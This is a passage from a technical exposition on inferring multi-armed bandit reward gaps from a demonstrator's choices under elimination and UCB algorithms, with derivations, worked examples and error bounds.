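Averaging over many runs would not remove these errors, because they do not come from sampling. The 2 is easy to leave out. Guo and colleagues omit it in one step of their proof, where it does no harm because it affects only the constant. The first three mistakes would multiply every arm's estimated gap by the same factor, so the observer would still get the ratios between gaps right.

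Even-Dar and colleagues, like Guo and colleagues, remove an arm when it falls two widths below the leader, but their width is √(log(cKn²/δ)/n), where δ is the allowed probability of error and c is a constant greater than 4. (The table uses c = 5 and δ = 0.05.) Their demonstrator doesn't need T, but the observer has to know δ instead. Because n also appears inside the logarithm, an observer who mistook one width for the other would get even the ratios between gaps slightly wrong.

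The T in the formula is the number of rounds the demonstrator planned for, which may differ from the number the observer watched. As *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) points out, elimination in its usual form requires the demonstrator to know T in advance. The doubling trick avoids this requirement by having the demonstrator start afresh in phases of 2, 4, 8, 16 rounds and so on, forgetting everything it learned in the previous phase. Slivkins considers the forgetting impractical, but it would be useful to an observer. In 10,000 rounds of the running example, the last five phases would each be long enough for the demonstrator to drop arm 2, so the observer could estimate the gap five times and average the results. However, the demonstrator would have about five times as much regret.

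The observer also needs to know when the demonstrator applies the test. In *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026), the demonstrator pulls arms in batches and can drop an arm only at the end of a batch. Suppose the demonstrator in the running example used Guo and colleagues' width but applied the test only after every 200 pulls of each arm. It would usually keep arm 2 after 200 pulls and drop it after 400. An observer who thought it applied the test after every pass would report a gap of 0.43. An observer who knew about the batches could conclude only that the believed gap was below 0.61 at the first test and at least 0.43 at the second. The estimate is precise only when the last test that keeps the arm and the first that drops it are close together.

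## How can rewards be read from a UCB demonstrator?

A UCB demonstrator keeps returning to the worse arms, at longer and longer intervals. Because it never drops an arm for good, an observer can't infer the gap in mean reward from when an arm is dropped. But each time the demonstrator switches from a worse arm back to the best one, its scores for the two arms must be almost equal. An observer who knows how it computes those scores can estimate the gap from how often it has pulled each arm by then.

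### The UCB rule

Guo and colleagues give their UCB demonstrator the same confidence width, C(n), as their elimination demonstrator. The difference is that each arm now has its own width, because the arms have different pull counts. The demonstrator works as follows:

1. It pulls every arm once.
2. It adds each arm's confidence width to its sample mean. The sum is the arm's upper bound.
3. It pulls the arm with the highest upper bound, updates that arm's sample mean and width, and goes back to step 2.

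An arm can have a high upper bound because it has given high rewards or because the demonstrator has rarely tried it. Each pull shrinks the arm's width and so usually lowers its upper bound. Since the demonstrator always pulls the arm with the highest bound, all the bounds soon become and stay roughly equal. If two arms have equal upper bounds, the one with the lower sample mean has a width that is larger by the same amount. The observer can't see the sample means but can calculate the widths.

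Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, make this precise by comparing UCB with an imaginary noiseless version, in which every sample mean equals the true mean and the demonstrator can divide its pulls into fractions. All the upper bounds are then exactly equal, so for each worse arm i

C(nᵢ) − C(n*) = Δᵢ,

where n* is the best arm's pull count. The counts must also add up to the number of rounds, and together these conditions determine all of them. Han and colleagues prove, for Gaussian rewards, that the ratio of the real counts to the noiseless ones approaches 1 as the demonstration gets longer. In their simulations of 3,000 rounds with two arms, the average counts were already close to the predicted ones. *Thompson sampling* (2026) likewise describes UCB's pull counts as behaving essentially as if the rewards had no noise, provided the demonstrator explores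 enough.

Han and colleagues use the equation to predict pull counts, and hence regret, from the gaps. Guo and colleagues' estimator, which is older, in effect solves the same equation for the gaps, given the pull counts.

In the running example with α near 0, the noiseless demonstrator pulls arm 2 about 19 times in the first 100 rounds, 26 more by round 1,000, and 17 more in the remaining 9,000 rounds. By the end it pulls arm 2 about once every 2,000 rounds, whereas the elimination demonstrator would have dropped it after 590.

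### Reading the gap from the last switch

The observer again takes the most-pulled arm to be the best. For every other arm, it finds the switching round, which is now the last pull of that arm that comes before some later pull of the most-pulled arm. It then reports the difference between the two arms' widths at that round:

Δ̂ᵢ = C(nᵢ) − C(n*).

To derive the estimator, suppose that the switching round is the nth pull of arm i, and that the demonstrator has pulled the best arm m times by then. Let D be the amount by which arm i's sample mean trails the best arm's. The demonstrator chose arm i, so arm i's upper bound was at least as high as the best arm's, and D was at most C(n − 1) − C(m). When the demonstrator next pulls the best arm, the opposite must hold, so D is then at least C(n) − C(m). Between these two choices, the best arm's sample mean and width don't change, and arm i receives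 just one new reward, which moves its sample mean by at most 1/n. Therefore, after that reward,

C(n) − C(m) ≤ D ≤ C(n − 1) − C(m) + 1/n.

With more than two arms, the demonstrator may pull other arms in between, but this affects neither side of the inequality.

After 10,000 rounds of the running example, the upper bounds are equal when the demonstrator has pulled arm 2 about 62 times and arm 1 about 9,938 times. The widths are then 0.545 for arm 2 and 0.043 for arm 1, so the estimated gap is 0.50. The switching round comes slightly earlier, around round 9,130 in a noiseless run, when arm 1's width is 0.045 and the estimate is still 0.50. The inequality determines the believed gap to within about 0.02. This is less precise than the 0.008 for elimination, because each reward matters more when there are only 62 of them.

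The best arm's width is easy to neglect because it goes to zero in a long demonstration. An observer who left it out would report a gap of 0.545, which is equivalent to using the classical formula for UCB's pull count, 2·log T/Δ². Han and colleagues show that, for rewards of variance 1, the regret this formula implies is accurate only if the gaps are much larger than √(K·log T/T), which is about 0.04 here. If the gap were 0.05, the demonstrator would pull arm 2 about 1,930 times, and the widths would be 0.098 for arm 2 and 0.048 for the best arm. Leaving out the best arm's width would then nearly double the estimated gap.

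### Why the last switch?

Every switch from arm 2 to arm 1 gives an estimate of the gap, and a typical demonstration contains dozens of these switches. The table shows what the observer would calculate at three points in the running example, using the noiseless pull counts rounded to whole pulls.

| Round | Pulls of arm 2 | Width of arm 2 | Width of arm 1 | Estimated gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
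| 100 | 19 | 0.985 | 0.477 | 0.51 | 0.110 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 0.640 | 0.139 | 0.50 | 0.066 |
| 10,000 | 62 | 0.545 | 0.043 | 0.50 | 0.055 |

The estimates are all about right on average, but the early ones depend on few rewards. Averaging them with the last one wouldn't help, because the sample mean after 62 pulls already includes the first 45 rewards, and giving those rewards extra weight would only make the estimate noisier. For fixed pull counts, the best weighted average of an early sample mean and a later one puts all the weight on the later one.

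The demonstrator also has to pull the best arm, arm 1, again after the switching round. A pull of arm 2 alone shows only that the believed gap was small enough for the demonstrator to try arm 2 again. If the demonstration ended during a run of such pulls, the observer would not know how many more were to come. The next pull of arm 1 sets a lower limit on the believed gap.

### How UCB compares with elimination

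The standard error of 0.055 comes almost entirely from arm 2. Arm 2's sample mean is based on about 62 rewards, while arm 1's is based on thousands and has a standard error of about 0.004. The calculation treats the pull counts as fixed, although they depend on the rewards. Han and colleagues justify this for long demonstrations with Gaussian rewards by proving that each arm's sample mean is approximately normal, with the same spread as if the count had been set in advance. In about two runs out of three, the demonstrator would pull arm 2 between 51 and 77 times, and the observer's estimate of the gap would range from 0.56 at 51 pulls to 0.45 at 77.

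An observer who had seen all of arm 2's rewards and knew arm 1's mean would also have a standard error of about 0.055. So not seeing the rewards barely increases the observer's error with a UCB demonstrator, whereas with elimination it increases the error by about 40%.

There is also a small bias. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, explain that when an arm has paid unusually well, the demonstrator pulls it more, and the new rewards bring its sample mean back down. When an arm has paid unusually badly, the demonstrator pulls it less, so the low sample mean persists. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the size of the bias as

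−Cov(sample mean, pull count)/E[pull count].

This bias is about −0.01 for arm 2 in the running example and negligible for arm 1, so the demonstrator tends to overestimate the gap slightly. The observer reports the lower end of the range in the inequality above, which offsets part of the overestimate. Nie and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of another UCB algorithm, where the best arm's bias soon disappeared but the worse arms' sample means could stay too low.

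The next table compares the two demonstrators in the running example. The UCB rows use the noiseless pull counts.

| Demonstrator | α | Pulls of arm 2 | Regret | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Near 0 | 295 | 148 | 0.036 |
| UCB | Near 0 | 62 | 31 | 0.055 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 125 | 63 | 0.039 |
| UCB | 0.25 | 210 | 105 | 0.030 |
| UCB | 0.31 | 289 | 145 | 0.026 |

With the same width formula, elimination has almost five times the regret of UCB, but the observer's error is about a third smaller. The elimination demonstrator keeps pulling arm 2 until the gap between the sample means reaches two widths. The UCB demonstrator compares one upper bound with another, so it rarely pulls arm 2 once the gap is about one width. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the pull count, elimination pulls arm 2 about four times as often as UCB in a very long demonstration,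 and somewhat more than that here.

If the two demonstrators have similar regret, however, the observer's error is smaller with UCB. A UCB demonstrator with α = 0.31 has about the same regret as elimination with α near 0, but the observer's error is 0.026 instead of 0.036. With α = 0.25, UCB has both lower regret and a smaller error. The elimination demonstrator has pulled arm 1 only 295 times when it drops arm 2, so half the variance of the observer's estimate comes from arm 1. Later pulls improve its estimate of arm 1, but it never reconsiders arm 2, whereas a UCB demonstrator keeps comparing arm 2 with an increasingly accurate estimate of arm 1. Guo and colleagues' error bound, with its unspecified constant, does not show this advantage.

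The observer also learns more from UCB than from elimination when the gap is too small for elimination to finish. With a gap of 0.05 and after 10,000 rounds, the UCB demonstrator would have pulled arm 1 about four times as often as arm 2, and the observer could estimate the gap with a standard error of about 0.011.

With the third arm, whose mean is 0.5, the UCB demonstrator would pull arm 2 about 62 times and arm 3 about 214 times. The observer would estimate each arm's gap from that arm's switching round. The regret would be about 85, compared with about 442 for elimination.

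But the observer must use the estimator that matches the demonstrator's algorithm. The elimination estimator applied to 62 pulls gives a gap of 1.09, which is impossible for rewards between 0 and 1. The UCB estimator applied to an elimination demonstrator gives a gap of about zero, because that demonstrator has pulled both arms equally often by the last switch. The observer can usually avoid this mistake by checking whether the demonstrator returns to arm 2 after a long absence.

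### Why the proof is harder

As with elimination, Guo and colleagues bound the observer's error by the slack in the inequality plus the errors in the two sample means at the switching round. To show that these terms are small, they need both arms to have been pulled many times by that round.

For elimination, one pull count is enough because the demonstrator has pulled all the surviving arms equally often. For UCB there are two different counts, and the switching round depends on the rewards. Even if the best arm has the most pulls by the end, it may have had few at the switching round. Suppose the demonstrator pulled arm 2 many times at the start, tried arm 1 only a few times, and then stayed with arm 1 until the end. The switching round would come early, when arm 1's sample mean could still be far from its true mean. The proof has to show that such an early switch almost never happens.

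The argument again uses κᵢ from the elimination proof, which is 147 in the running example. Guo and colleagues first show that the demonstrator almost certainly pulls arm i at least some fixed fraction of κᵢ times by the switching round. If the demonstration meets the theorem's length condition, the worse arms together get too few pulls to fill its third quarter, so the demonstrator must pull the best arm at least once in that quarter. By then the best arm's width is small. If arm i had still not reached the required count by the end of the quarter, its width would have been large enough to keep its upper bound above the best arm's throughout, and the demonstrator could not have pulled the best arm in that quarter. Arm i must therefore have reached the required count by then. The demonstrator also pulls the best arm in the final quarter, so the switching round can't come before arm i's last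 pull in the first three quarters.

Guo and colleagues give the fraction as 1/32, but their inequalities seem to require a smaller one, about 1/250. This does not affect the theorem, which states only that some constant exists.

The next step is to show that the best arm has also had enough pulls. Consider the moment just before arm i's pull count reaches the required level. Let n be arm i's count at that moment and m the best arm's. There are two cases:

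- The best arm has had at least a thirty-sixth as many pulls as arm i. Its count can only rise before the switching round, so it is large enough for the proof.
- The best arm has had fewer pulls than that, so its width is more than six times arm i's. At these early counts, each sample mean is very likely to be within C/√2 of its true mean. The best arm's upper bound is then at least μ* + 0.29·C(m), and arm i's is at most μᵢ + 1.71·C(n). Since C(m) is more than six times C(n), the best arm's upper bound is higher. But the demonstrator is about to pull arm i, so this case is impossible.

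Guo and colleagues use a cut-off of about a thirtieth and rely on the gap between the means to make up the rest. They believe this is the first lower bound of its kind, and note that it does not follow from earlier bounds on the total number of times UCB pulls each arm.

The best arm's sample mean needs a further argument because the arm's count at the switching round could be almost anything up to T, whereas for the worse arms the proof only has to consider the first 8κᵢ rewards on the tape. A single bound covering all the best arm's possible counts would contain log T, making it too large when the count is near its minimum. Guo and colleagues therefore use two bounds. The first covers counts up to κᵢ² and contains only log κᵢ. The second covers larger counts and contains log T, but with that many pulls it still gives an error of at most 1/√(4κᵢ).

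The constants in this proof are very loose. In the running example, the proof's lower bound on pulls of arm 1 by the switching round is less than one, while the noiseless calculation gives about 9,070.

### When the most-pulled arm is not the best

If the most-pulled arm isn't the best one, the observer wrongly assigns it μ* and measures the other arms' gaps from an arm whose true mean is lower than μ*. Apart from sampling error, the estimated mean of each remaining worse arm is then too high by the most-pulled arm's true gap.

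The observer is most likely to get the order of the top two arms wrong when they are nearly tied. *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm* (2024) shows that a UCB demonstrator pulls near-optimal arms equally often in the long run, so their pull counts are a poor guide to which is better. Suppose the means are 0.75 and 0.74. After 10,000 rounds, the noiseless counts are about 5,800 and 4,200, but the second arm would have more pulls in roughly one run in eight. The observer would then report the second arm's mean as 0.75 instead of 0.74, and would also overestimate the mean of any much worse third arm by about 0.01. The estimates would still be close despite the wrong order.

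A large mistake is much less likely. For arm 2 of the running example to have the most pulls after 10,000 rounds, arm 1's upper bound would have to fall to about 0.31, which is arm 2's mean plus its width after 5,000 pulls. Even if arm 1 never gave a reward, its bound would take 191 pulls to fall that far. Unlike the greedy learner that Chan and colleagues describe, a UCB demonstrator keeps returning to an arm with few pulls, because the arm's large width keeps its upper bound high.

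## How much must the demonstrator explore for accurate estimates?

With both elimination and UCB, the observer's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the demonstrator pulls the worse arm. Guo and colleagues prove that no demonstrator or estimator can improve on this rate. The observer can estimate a bad arm accurately only if the demonstrator pulls it often, which lowers the demonstrator's reward.

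### A limit for every demonstrator

The limit applies to 0/1 rewards when every arm's mean lies between 1/4 and 3/4, a range that just includes the running example. Take any such bandit, any demonstrator and any worse arm i, and let n be the expected number of times the demonstrator pulls arm i in T rounds. Then there is a second, very similar bandit such that every estimator has an expected error for arm i of at least

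(1/16)·min(1/√n, 1)

on one bandit or the other. This is true even if the observer knows the demonstrator's algorithm and the best mean μ*.

The theorem needs the second bandit because an observer can be right by luck. An observer who always reports 0.25 for arm 2 makes no error in the running example, even if the demonstrator never explores, but is wrong whenever arm 2 has a different mean.

The UCB demonstrator with α near 0 pulls arm 2 about 62 times, so the bound is 0.008. The observer's average absolute error is about 0.044, more than five times as large. The bound is therefore a better guide to how the error depends on n than to the size of the error.

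### Why no estimator can do better

The proof has four steps:

1. **Build the second bandit.** Change arm i's mean by a small amount ε, upwards if the mean is at most 1/2 and downwards otherwise. Leave the other arms alone.
2. **Relate the error to how different the two bandits look.** Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two bandits give to any event. The larger of the observer's two expected errors is at least (ε/2)(1 − d). If d is zero, for example, the observer can do no better than report the midpoint, which is wrong by ε/2 on both bandits.
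3. **Bound d.** Only arm i differs between the bandits, so only its rewards can help to tell them apart. The average evidence in one reward is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two versions of arm i, which is at most (16/3)ε². The total is at most n times that, which implies d ≤ ε√(8n/3).
4. **Choose ε.** A larger ε makes confusing the two bandits more costly but also less likely. Setting ε to about 0.31/√n keeps d at or below 1/2, so the error is at least ε/4, or about 0.077/√n. Guo and colleagues round this down to 1/(16√n).

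With 62 pulls, ε is 0.039, so the observer can't reliably tell whether arm 2's mean is 0.25 or 0.289.

The third step is difficult because the pull count is random and depends on the rewards. Guo and colleagues use a lemma from *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014). The lemma shows that only the expected count matters. Kaufmann and colleagues developed it to determine how many pulls a player needs to find the best arms.

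The restriction on the means keeps the KL divergence small. If an arm almost never gives a reward, even a small increase in its mean is easy to detect, so the observer's error can be smaller.

The proof also needs ε to be no larger than the gap, a condition that Guo and colleagues do not state. If ε were larger, raising arm i's mean would make it the best arm and change μ*, which the observer is supposed to know. The condition holds when n is more than about 0.094/Δ², and the elimination and UCB demonstrators pull each worse arm far more often than that. For a demonstrator that explores less, lowering arm i's mean instead would give a similar bound with a smaller constant.

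### What the observer loses by not seeing the rewards

The events in step 2 can involve rewards as well as choices, so the same bound applies to an observer who sees every reward. Averaging arm i's rewards would give this observer an error on the order of 1/√n. For elimination and UCB, Guo and colleagues' estimators achieve the same rate apart from a factor of √log(n√K), where K is the number of arms. Hiding the rewards therefore increases the observer's error by at most a logarithmic factor, apart from constants.

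The logarithm seems to be an artifact of the proof. Guo and colleagues require the sample means to be accurate at every possible pull count and add up the failure probabilities for each count. But successive sample means share almost all their rewards, so they tend to fail together. With two arms, Kolmogorov's maximal inequality, which bounds the largest of a series of running sums, should remove the logarithm. This agrees with the running example, where hiding the rewards increased the error by about 40% for elimination and hardly at all for UCB.

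### Exploration is necessary but not sufficient

The theorem shows that accurate estimates require enough exploration, but more exploration doesn't guarantee them. In the running example, the explore-then-commit demonstrator pulls arm 2 about 232 times, nearly four times as often as UCB. An observer who saw those rewards could estimate arm 2's mean with a standard error of 0.028. But an observer who sees only the choices can't tell a gap of 0.5 from a gap of 0.4, however long the demonstration. What the demonstrator learns by exploring helps this observer only if it affects the demonstrator's later choices.

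### The price in regret

With two arms, the demonstrator's regret R is Δ·n, so the smallest achievable error is of order

√(Δ/R).

For UCB in the running example, the standard error is close to σ√(Δ/R), where σ, the standard deviation of arm 2's rewards, is about 0.43. A regret of 31 gives a standard error of 0.055. Halving the error requires four times the regret. With more than two arms, total regret is a poor guide to the error for any one arm, because most of the regret may come from pulling the others.

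Analysts who see the rewards face a similar tradeoff. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, describe earlier work by Simchi-Levi and Wang on how accurately the differences between arms can be estimated at a given level of regret. They attribute the tradeoff mainly to the fact that low-regret algorithms rarely pull the worse arms.

A demonstrator that cares only about its own reward still has to explore a little. Kaufmann and colleagues restate a result by Lai and Robbins (1985), which implies that a demonstrator with low regret on every bandit must, in the long run, pull each suboptimal arm i at least about (log T)/KL times over T rounds, where KL is the divergence between arm i and the best arm. In the running example, KL is 0.55, so the bound is about 17 pulls in 10,000 rounds.

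Guo and colleagues' UCB demonstrator pulls arm 2 almost four times as often as this, because its confidence width is larger than logarithmic regret requires. Wang and colleagues explain that, for rewards between 0 and 1, a UCB demonstrator with width √(ρ·log t/n) in round t has logarithmic regret on every bandit if ρ is greater than 1/2. If ρ is smaller, its regret can grow as a power of T on some bandits. Guo and colleagues use ρ = 2. With ρ just above 1/2, the demonstrator would pull arm 2 about 17 times and its regret would fall from 31 to about 8, but the observer's standard error would nearly double, to about 0.11.

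### Why large gaps are harder to estimate

Elimination and UCB demonstrators pull a worse arm a number of times roughly proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the arm's gap, so the observer's error grows roughly in proportion to the gap. In the three-armed example with UCB, the standard error is 0.055 for arm 2, whose gap is 0.5, and 0.034 for arm 3, whose gap is 0.25. The errors are similar as percentages of the gap, at 11% and 14%.

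Guo and colleagues say that the squared error grows almost linearly with the gap. This is true for demonstrations with the same regret. But if T and α are fixed, their theorem implies that the squared error grows roughly as the square of the gap.

### How long the demonstration must be

Since the error shrinks as 1/√n, halving it takes four times as many pulls of the worse arm. The number of extra rounds needed depends on how quickly the demonstrator's exploration grows. The following estimates ignore the logarithmic factor in Guo and colleagues' upper bound.

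When α is near 0, n is proportional to log T, so halving the error requires raising T to the fourth power, as in the earlier jump from 10⁴ to 10¹⁶ rounds. For larger α, n eventually grows as T^α, so halving the error requires multiplying T by 4^(1/α), which is 256 when α is 0.25 and about 10,000 when α is 0.15.

These factors are slightly pessimistic for shorter demonstrations, because n is proportional to T^α − 1, not T^α. The table uses the exact formula for the elimination demonstrator in the running example.

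| α | Standard error after 10,000 rounds | Rounds needed to halve it | Regret after 10,000 rounds | Regret when the error has halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.036 | 10¹⁶ | 148 | 590 |
| 0.15 | 0.024 | 26 million | 318 | 1,272 |
| 0.25 | 0.018 | 1.9 million | 576 | 2,304 |

The regret quadruples in every row, so α affects how long the demonstrator takes to halve the error but not the factor by which its regret grows. An observer who can influence the demonstrator should therefore ask it to explore more rather than demonstrate for longer.

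### Bias in the demonstrator's sample means

The observer's estimate closely follows the difference between the demonstrator's sample means, so it inherits any bias in them. Nie and colleagues give an example small enough to solve exactly. A player pulls each of two arms once, then gives the third pull to whichever arm paid more, or to arm 1 if they tied. With 0/1 rewards, the average errors in the two sample means are

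−½·μ₁(1 − μ₁)·μ₂ for arm 1 and −½·μ₂(1 − μ₂)·(1 − μ₁) for arm 2.

With the means from the running example, both biases are −0.023. Arm 2 gets a second pull only if it paid the first time and arm 1 did not. Its sample mean is then 1, so the second reward can only lower it or leave it unchanged. If arm 2 didn't pay the first time, its sample mean stays at 0. The two biases happen to be equal here, so the difference between the sample means is right on average.

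They do not cancel in a long UCB demonstration, where only the worse arm's bias matters. Wang and colleagues show that the bias of a worse arm's sample mean is approximately

−2σ²/(f√n),

where f is √(2·log T) for standard UCB. For arm 2 in the running example this gives −0.011, a fifth of the standard error. If the demonstrator pulled arm 2 four times as often by using a wider confidence width, the standard error would halve but the bias would fall to about a quarter. Wang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in estimating a worse arm is the small number of pulls, not the bias.

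The bias matters more if the observer averages many demonstrations, because averaging reduces the standard error (to 0.0055 with 100 independent runs) but not the bias. Wang and colleagues suggest correcting the bias with their formula. An observer who can't see the rewards could do this too, because the formula needs only T, the pull count and the variance, and for 0/1 rewards the variance follows from the estimated mean. The correction should be smaller than the formula gives, because the UCB estimator already returns the low end of the range for the believed gap.

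All of this assumes that the demonstration ends at a fixed time. Shin and colleagues show that the bias can be positive if good rewards make the demonstrator stop sooner. Suppose your friend at the casino alternates between two machines and leaves as soon as the first machine pays. If that machine pays with probability 0.75, your friend's sample mean for it will average 0.86. Picking the arm with the highest sample mean has a similar effect, since that arm has probably been lucky. A companion paper, *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019), gives conditions under which sample means converge to the true means despite such effects.

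### Confidence intervals

Guo and colleagues' upper bound applies to the average error and contains an unspecified constant, so the observer can't use it to calculate a margin of error for a particular estimate. Recent research provides confidence intervals for analysts who see the rewards. Much of it relies on stability, meaning that each arm's pull count becomes predictable, in percentage terms, as the demonstration gets longer. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) explains that the usual confidence intervals are then valid in long demonstrations, even though the algorithm chose what to sample.

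*Statistical Inference under Adaptive Sampling with LinUCB* (2025) shows that UCB is stable. Thompson sampling, which chooses arms at random according to how likely each is to be best, is not always stable. The paper *Thompson sampling* shows that the algorithm's pull counts become predictable for worse arms and for a single best arm, but not for arms that tie for best. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) shows that adding a bonus to the arms' estimated means restores stability.

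Ties also cause small errors in UCB's confidence intervals. For Gaussian rewards, Wang and colleagues calculate how often a standard test wrongly rejects the true mean of an arm that ties for best. With two tied arms, a standard deviation of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, their formula implies that a nominal 5% test wrongly rejects about 5.6% of the time when testing whether the mean is lower than claimed, and 4.4% when testing whether it is higher. In a two-sided test, these deviations from 5% roughly cancel.

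These results suggest an interval for an observer who sees only the choices. In the running example with UCB, the estimated gap is 0.50 with a standard error of 0.055, so an ordinary 95% interval runs from 0.39 to 0.61. The believed gap may be up to 0.02 higher than the estimate, so a more cautious interval would extend to 0.63. Guo and colleagues do not prove that such an interval would contain the true gap 95% of the time. The observer must also know the demonstrator's confidence width, because with the wrong width, a longer demonstration would shrink the interval around the wrong value.

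## What can be recovered when the algorithm is unknown?

The estimators for elimination and UCB both use the demonstrator's confidence width to turn pull counts into gaps. An observer who knows the width only up to a constant factor can recover the ratios between the gaps but not their size. An observer who knows only that the demonstrator has low regret can find a nearly optimal arm but can't tell how much worse the others are.

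### When a constant is missing

Suppose every reward doubles and the demonstrator's confidence widths double too. Every sample mean and upper bound then doubles, so a UCB demonstrator pulls the same arm as before in every round. An elimination demonstrator also drops the same arms at the same times, because both sides of its test double. The gaps between the arms' mean rewards double while the choices stay the same, so an observer who doesn't know the confidence widths can't recover the size of the gaps from the choices alone.

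The same is true of any other positive factor. An observer who knows that the width has the form A/√n, but not the value of A, can therefore recover the gaps only up to a common factor. Guo and colleagues point out that this is enough for statements such as "the second arm is twice as suboptimal as the third". In their formula for the width, T and α affect only A, so the observer doesn't need to know either of them. In the three-armed example with UCB, the pull counts after 10,000 rounds are about 9,724, 62 and 214. The ratio of the two gaps is then

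(1/√62 − 1/√9,724) / (1/√214 − 1/√9,724) ≈ 2.0,

which is correct. Its standard error is about 0.36, because it combines the errors of both gaps.

Demonstrators differ in A. When Guo and colleagues simulate experiments on battery charging, they replace the √2 in the width with 5σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, about 0.13 in their data. An observer who assumed √2 would overestimate every gap by a factor of about 2.1.

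Knowing one gap would fix the scale. If the observer knew that arm 3's mean is 0.25 below the best arm's, it could infer that arm 2's is about 0.5 below. Knowing the range of the rewards would only limit the size of the gaps. If rewards can't be negative and the best mean is 0.75, no gap can exceed 0.75, so arm 3's gap, which is about half of arm 2's, is at most about 0.375.

If the observer knows that every reward is either 0 or 1, it can rule out doubled payouts. Each reward then moves an arm's sample mean by a known amount, which affects how soon a UCB demonstrator returns to the arm. In principle, this gives weak evidence about A. An elimination demonstrator with two arms gives no such evidence, because the only informative number in the demonstration is how long it kept pulling the worse arm, and one number can't determine both the gap and A.

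A UCB demonstration also lets the observer test an assumed formula for the width. If the width is A/√n, then 1/√n − 1/√m should be roughly the same at every switch from arm 2 to arm 1, where n and m are the two arms' pull counts. In the running example, it is 0.118 after 100 rounds and 0.117 after both 1,000 and 10,000 rounds. If the observer wrongly assumed that the width shrank with the fourth root of the pull count, the corresponding difference would rise from 0.15 to 0.26, which could reveal the error. This check is a new suggestion, and it needs a long demonstration because the early values are noisy.

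### Estimating gaps from pull counts alone

One might hope to avoid the details of the algorithm altogether. Good demonstrators pull a worse arm about log T/Δ² times, up to a constant, which suggests the estimator

Δ̂ᵢ = C₀·√(log T/nᵢ),

with the same C₀ for every arm. Guo and colleagues consider this estimator and reject it as inconsistent. They say that its error does not shrink as T grows, because it ignores the round-by-round structure of the demonstrator's behaviour.

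The main difficulty is choosing the constant C₀. Suppose the demonstrator pulls arm i about cᵢ·log T/Δᵢ² times in a long demonstration. The estimate is then Δᵢ·C₀/√cᵢ, which is wrong by a fixed percentage however long the demonstration lasts, unless C₀ equals √cᵢ. For elimination with α near 0, cᵢ is 8 for every arm, and setting C₀ to √8 gives Guo and colleagues' consistent estimator.

The next table shows how much the constant matters. It adds a version of UCB that Han and colleagues trace to Lai (1987). Its upper bound for an arm is the largest mean m for which the KL divergence between the sample mean and m is at most log T/n. For 0/1 rewards, these bounds are much tighter than those from Guo and colleagues' width. All three demonstrators face the running example for 10,000 rounds, and the counts ignore noise.

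| Demonstrator | Pulls of arm 2 | Reported gap if C₀ = √2 | C₀ that would give 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | 295 | 0.25 | 2.83 |
| UCB | 62 | 0.55 | 1.30 |
| KL-based UCB | 15 | 1.11 | 0.64 |

An observer who didn't know which of these demonstrators it was watching couldn't choose C₀. With the KL-based demonstrator, using the same C₀ for every arm gets even the ratios between gaps wrong, because c differs from arm to arm. Suppose the best arm has mean 0.99 and two others have means 0.9 and 0.5. The true gaps are 0.09 and 0.49, a ratio of 5.4, but the ratio estimated from the pull counts in a long demonstration would be only 3.3.

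Guo and colleagues also compared this estimator with their own in simulations. A UCB demonstrator played two arms with means 1 and 0.5 and Gaussian rewards of variance 1, for between 500 and 1,000 rounds. They tried C₀ values of 0.2, 0.75, 1 and 1.5. If α was near 0, the right value in the limit is √2, or about 1.41, which they did not try. The best value is lower for short demonstrations, about 1.07 for 500 rounds and 1.14 for 1,000, because the estimator leaves out the best arm's width. If α was 0.15 or 0.25, as in their main simulations, the pull count grows faster than log T, and the estimate eventually falls to zero for any C₀. The comparison therefore shows that a wrong constant gives a wrong answer, but not that pull counts are insufficient when the rule is known.

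### Do pull counts suffice for a known UCB rule?

They do, provided that the observer also uses the best arm's count. *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm* proves that UCB's pull counts approach the noiseless ones, in percentage terms, even if the rewards aren't Gaussian. The observer can therefore put the final counts into the noiseless equation, C(nᵢ) − C(n*) = Δᵢ. With the width √(2·log T/n), this gives

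Δ̂ᵢ = √(2·log T)·(1/√nᵢ − 1/√n*).

This is Guo and colleagues' UCB estimator with the final counts instead of the counts at the switching round. Both estimators give 0.50 in the running example. Once the observer knows the rule, the order of the pulls adds very little information to the final counts.

The formula also works when the gap is too small for the demonstrator to settle on one arm. Han and colleagues show that it contains an earlier result by Kalvit and Zeevi (2021) for two arms whose gap shrinks in proportion to √(log T/T). Both arms then keep a fixed share of the pulls. If p is the worse arm's share, the gap is

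Δ = √(2·log T/T)·(1/√p − 1/√(1 − p)).

Suppose arm 2 gets 19.3% of the pulls over 10,000 rounds. If the observer knows that the demonstrator used UCB, the formula gives a gap of 0.05, whereas equal shares would imply a gap of zero. An observer who didn't know this couldn't infer the gap from the shares, because with Thompson sampling the shares of two equally good arms stay random however long the demonstration lasts, as *Thompson sampling* shows.

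The proof in *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm* compares the arms' upper bounds as the derivation of Guo and colleagues' estimator does, but at the last pull of each arm. If all the sample means are close to the true means, these comparisons give lower and upper limits on the gap, and the two limits converge as T grows. The estimate from the final counts is therefore consistent.

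However, the limits are very wide in practice. For the running example they are about 0.14 and 1.56, and the proof guarantees only a 35% chance that they hold after 10,000 rounds. Because they allow for an unlucky sample mean at every possible pull count, they are far wider than the actual standard error of 0.055 would suggest.

The guaranteed accuracy also improves slowly. When the gaps and the number of arms are fixed, Han and colleagues bound the relative error of the predicted counts by a constant times √(log log T/log T). Halving this bound from its value at 10,000 rounds would take a demonstration of about 10³¹ rounds. Halving the standard error would take only 10¹⁶ rounds, so part of the slowness comes from the proof.

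### When the observer knows only that the demonstrator is efficient

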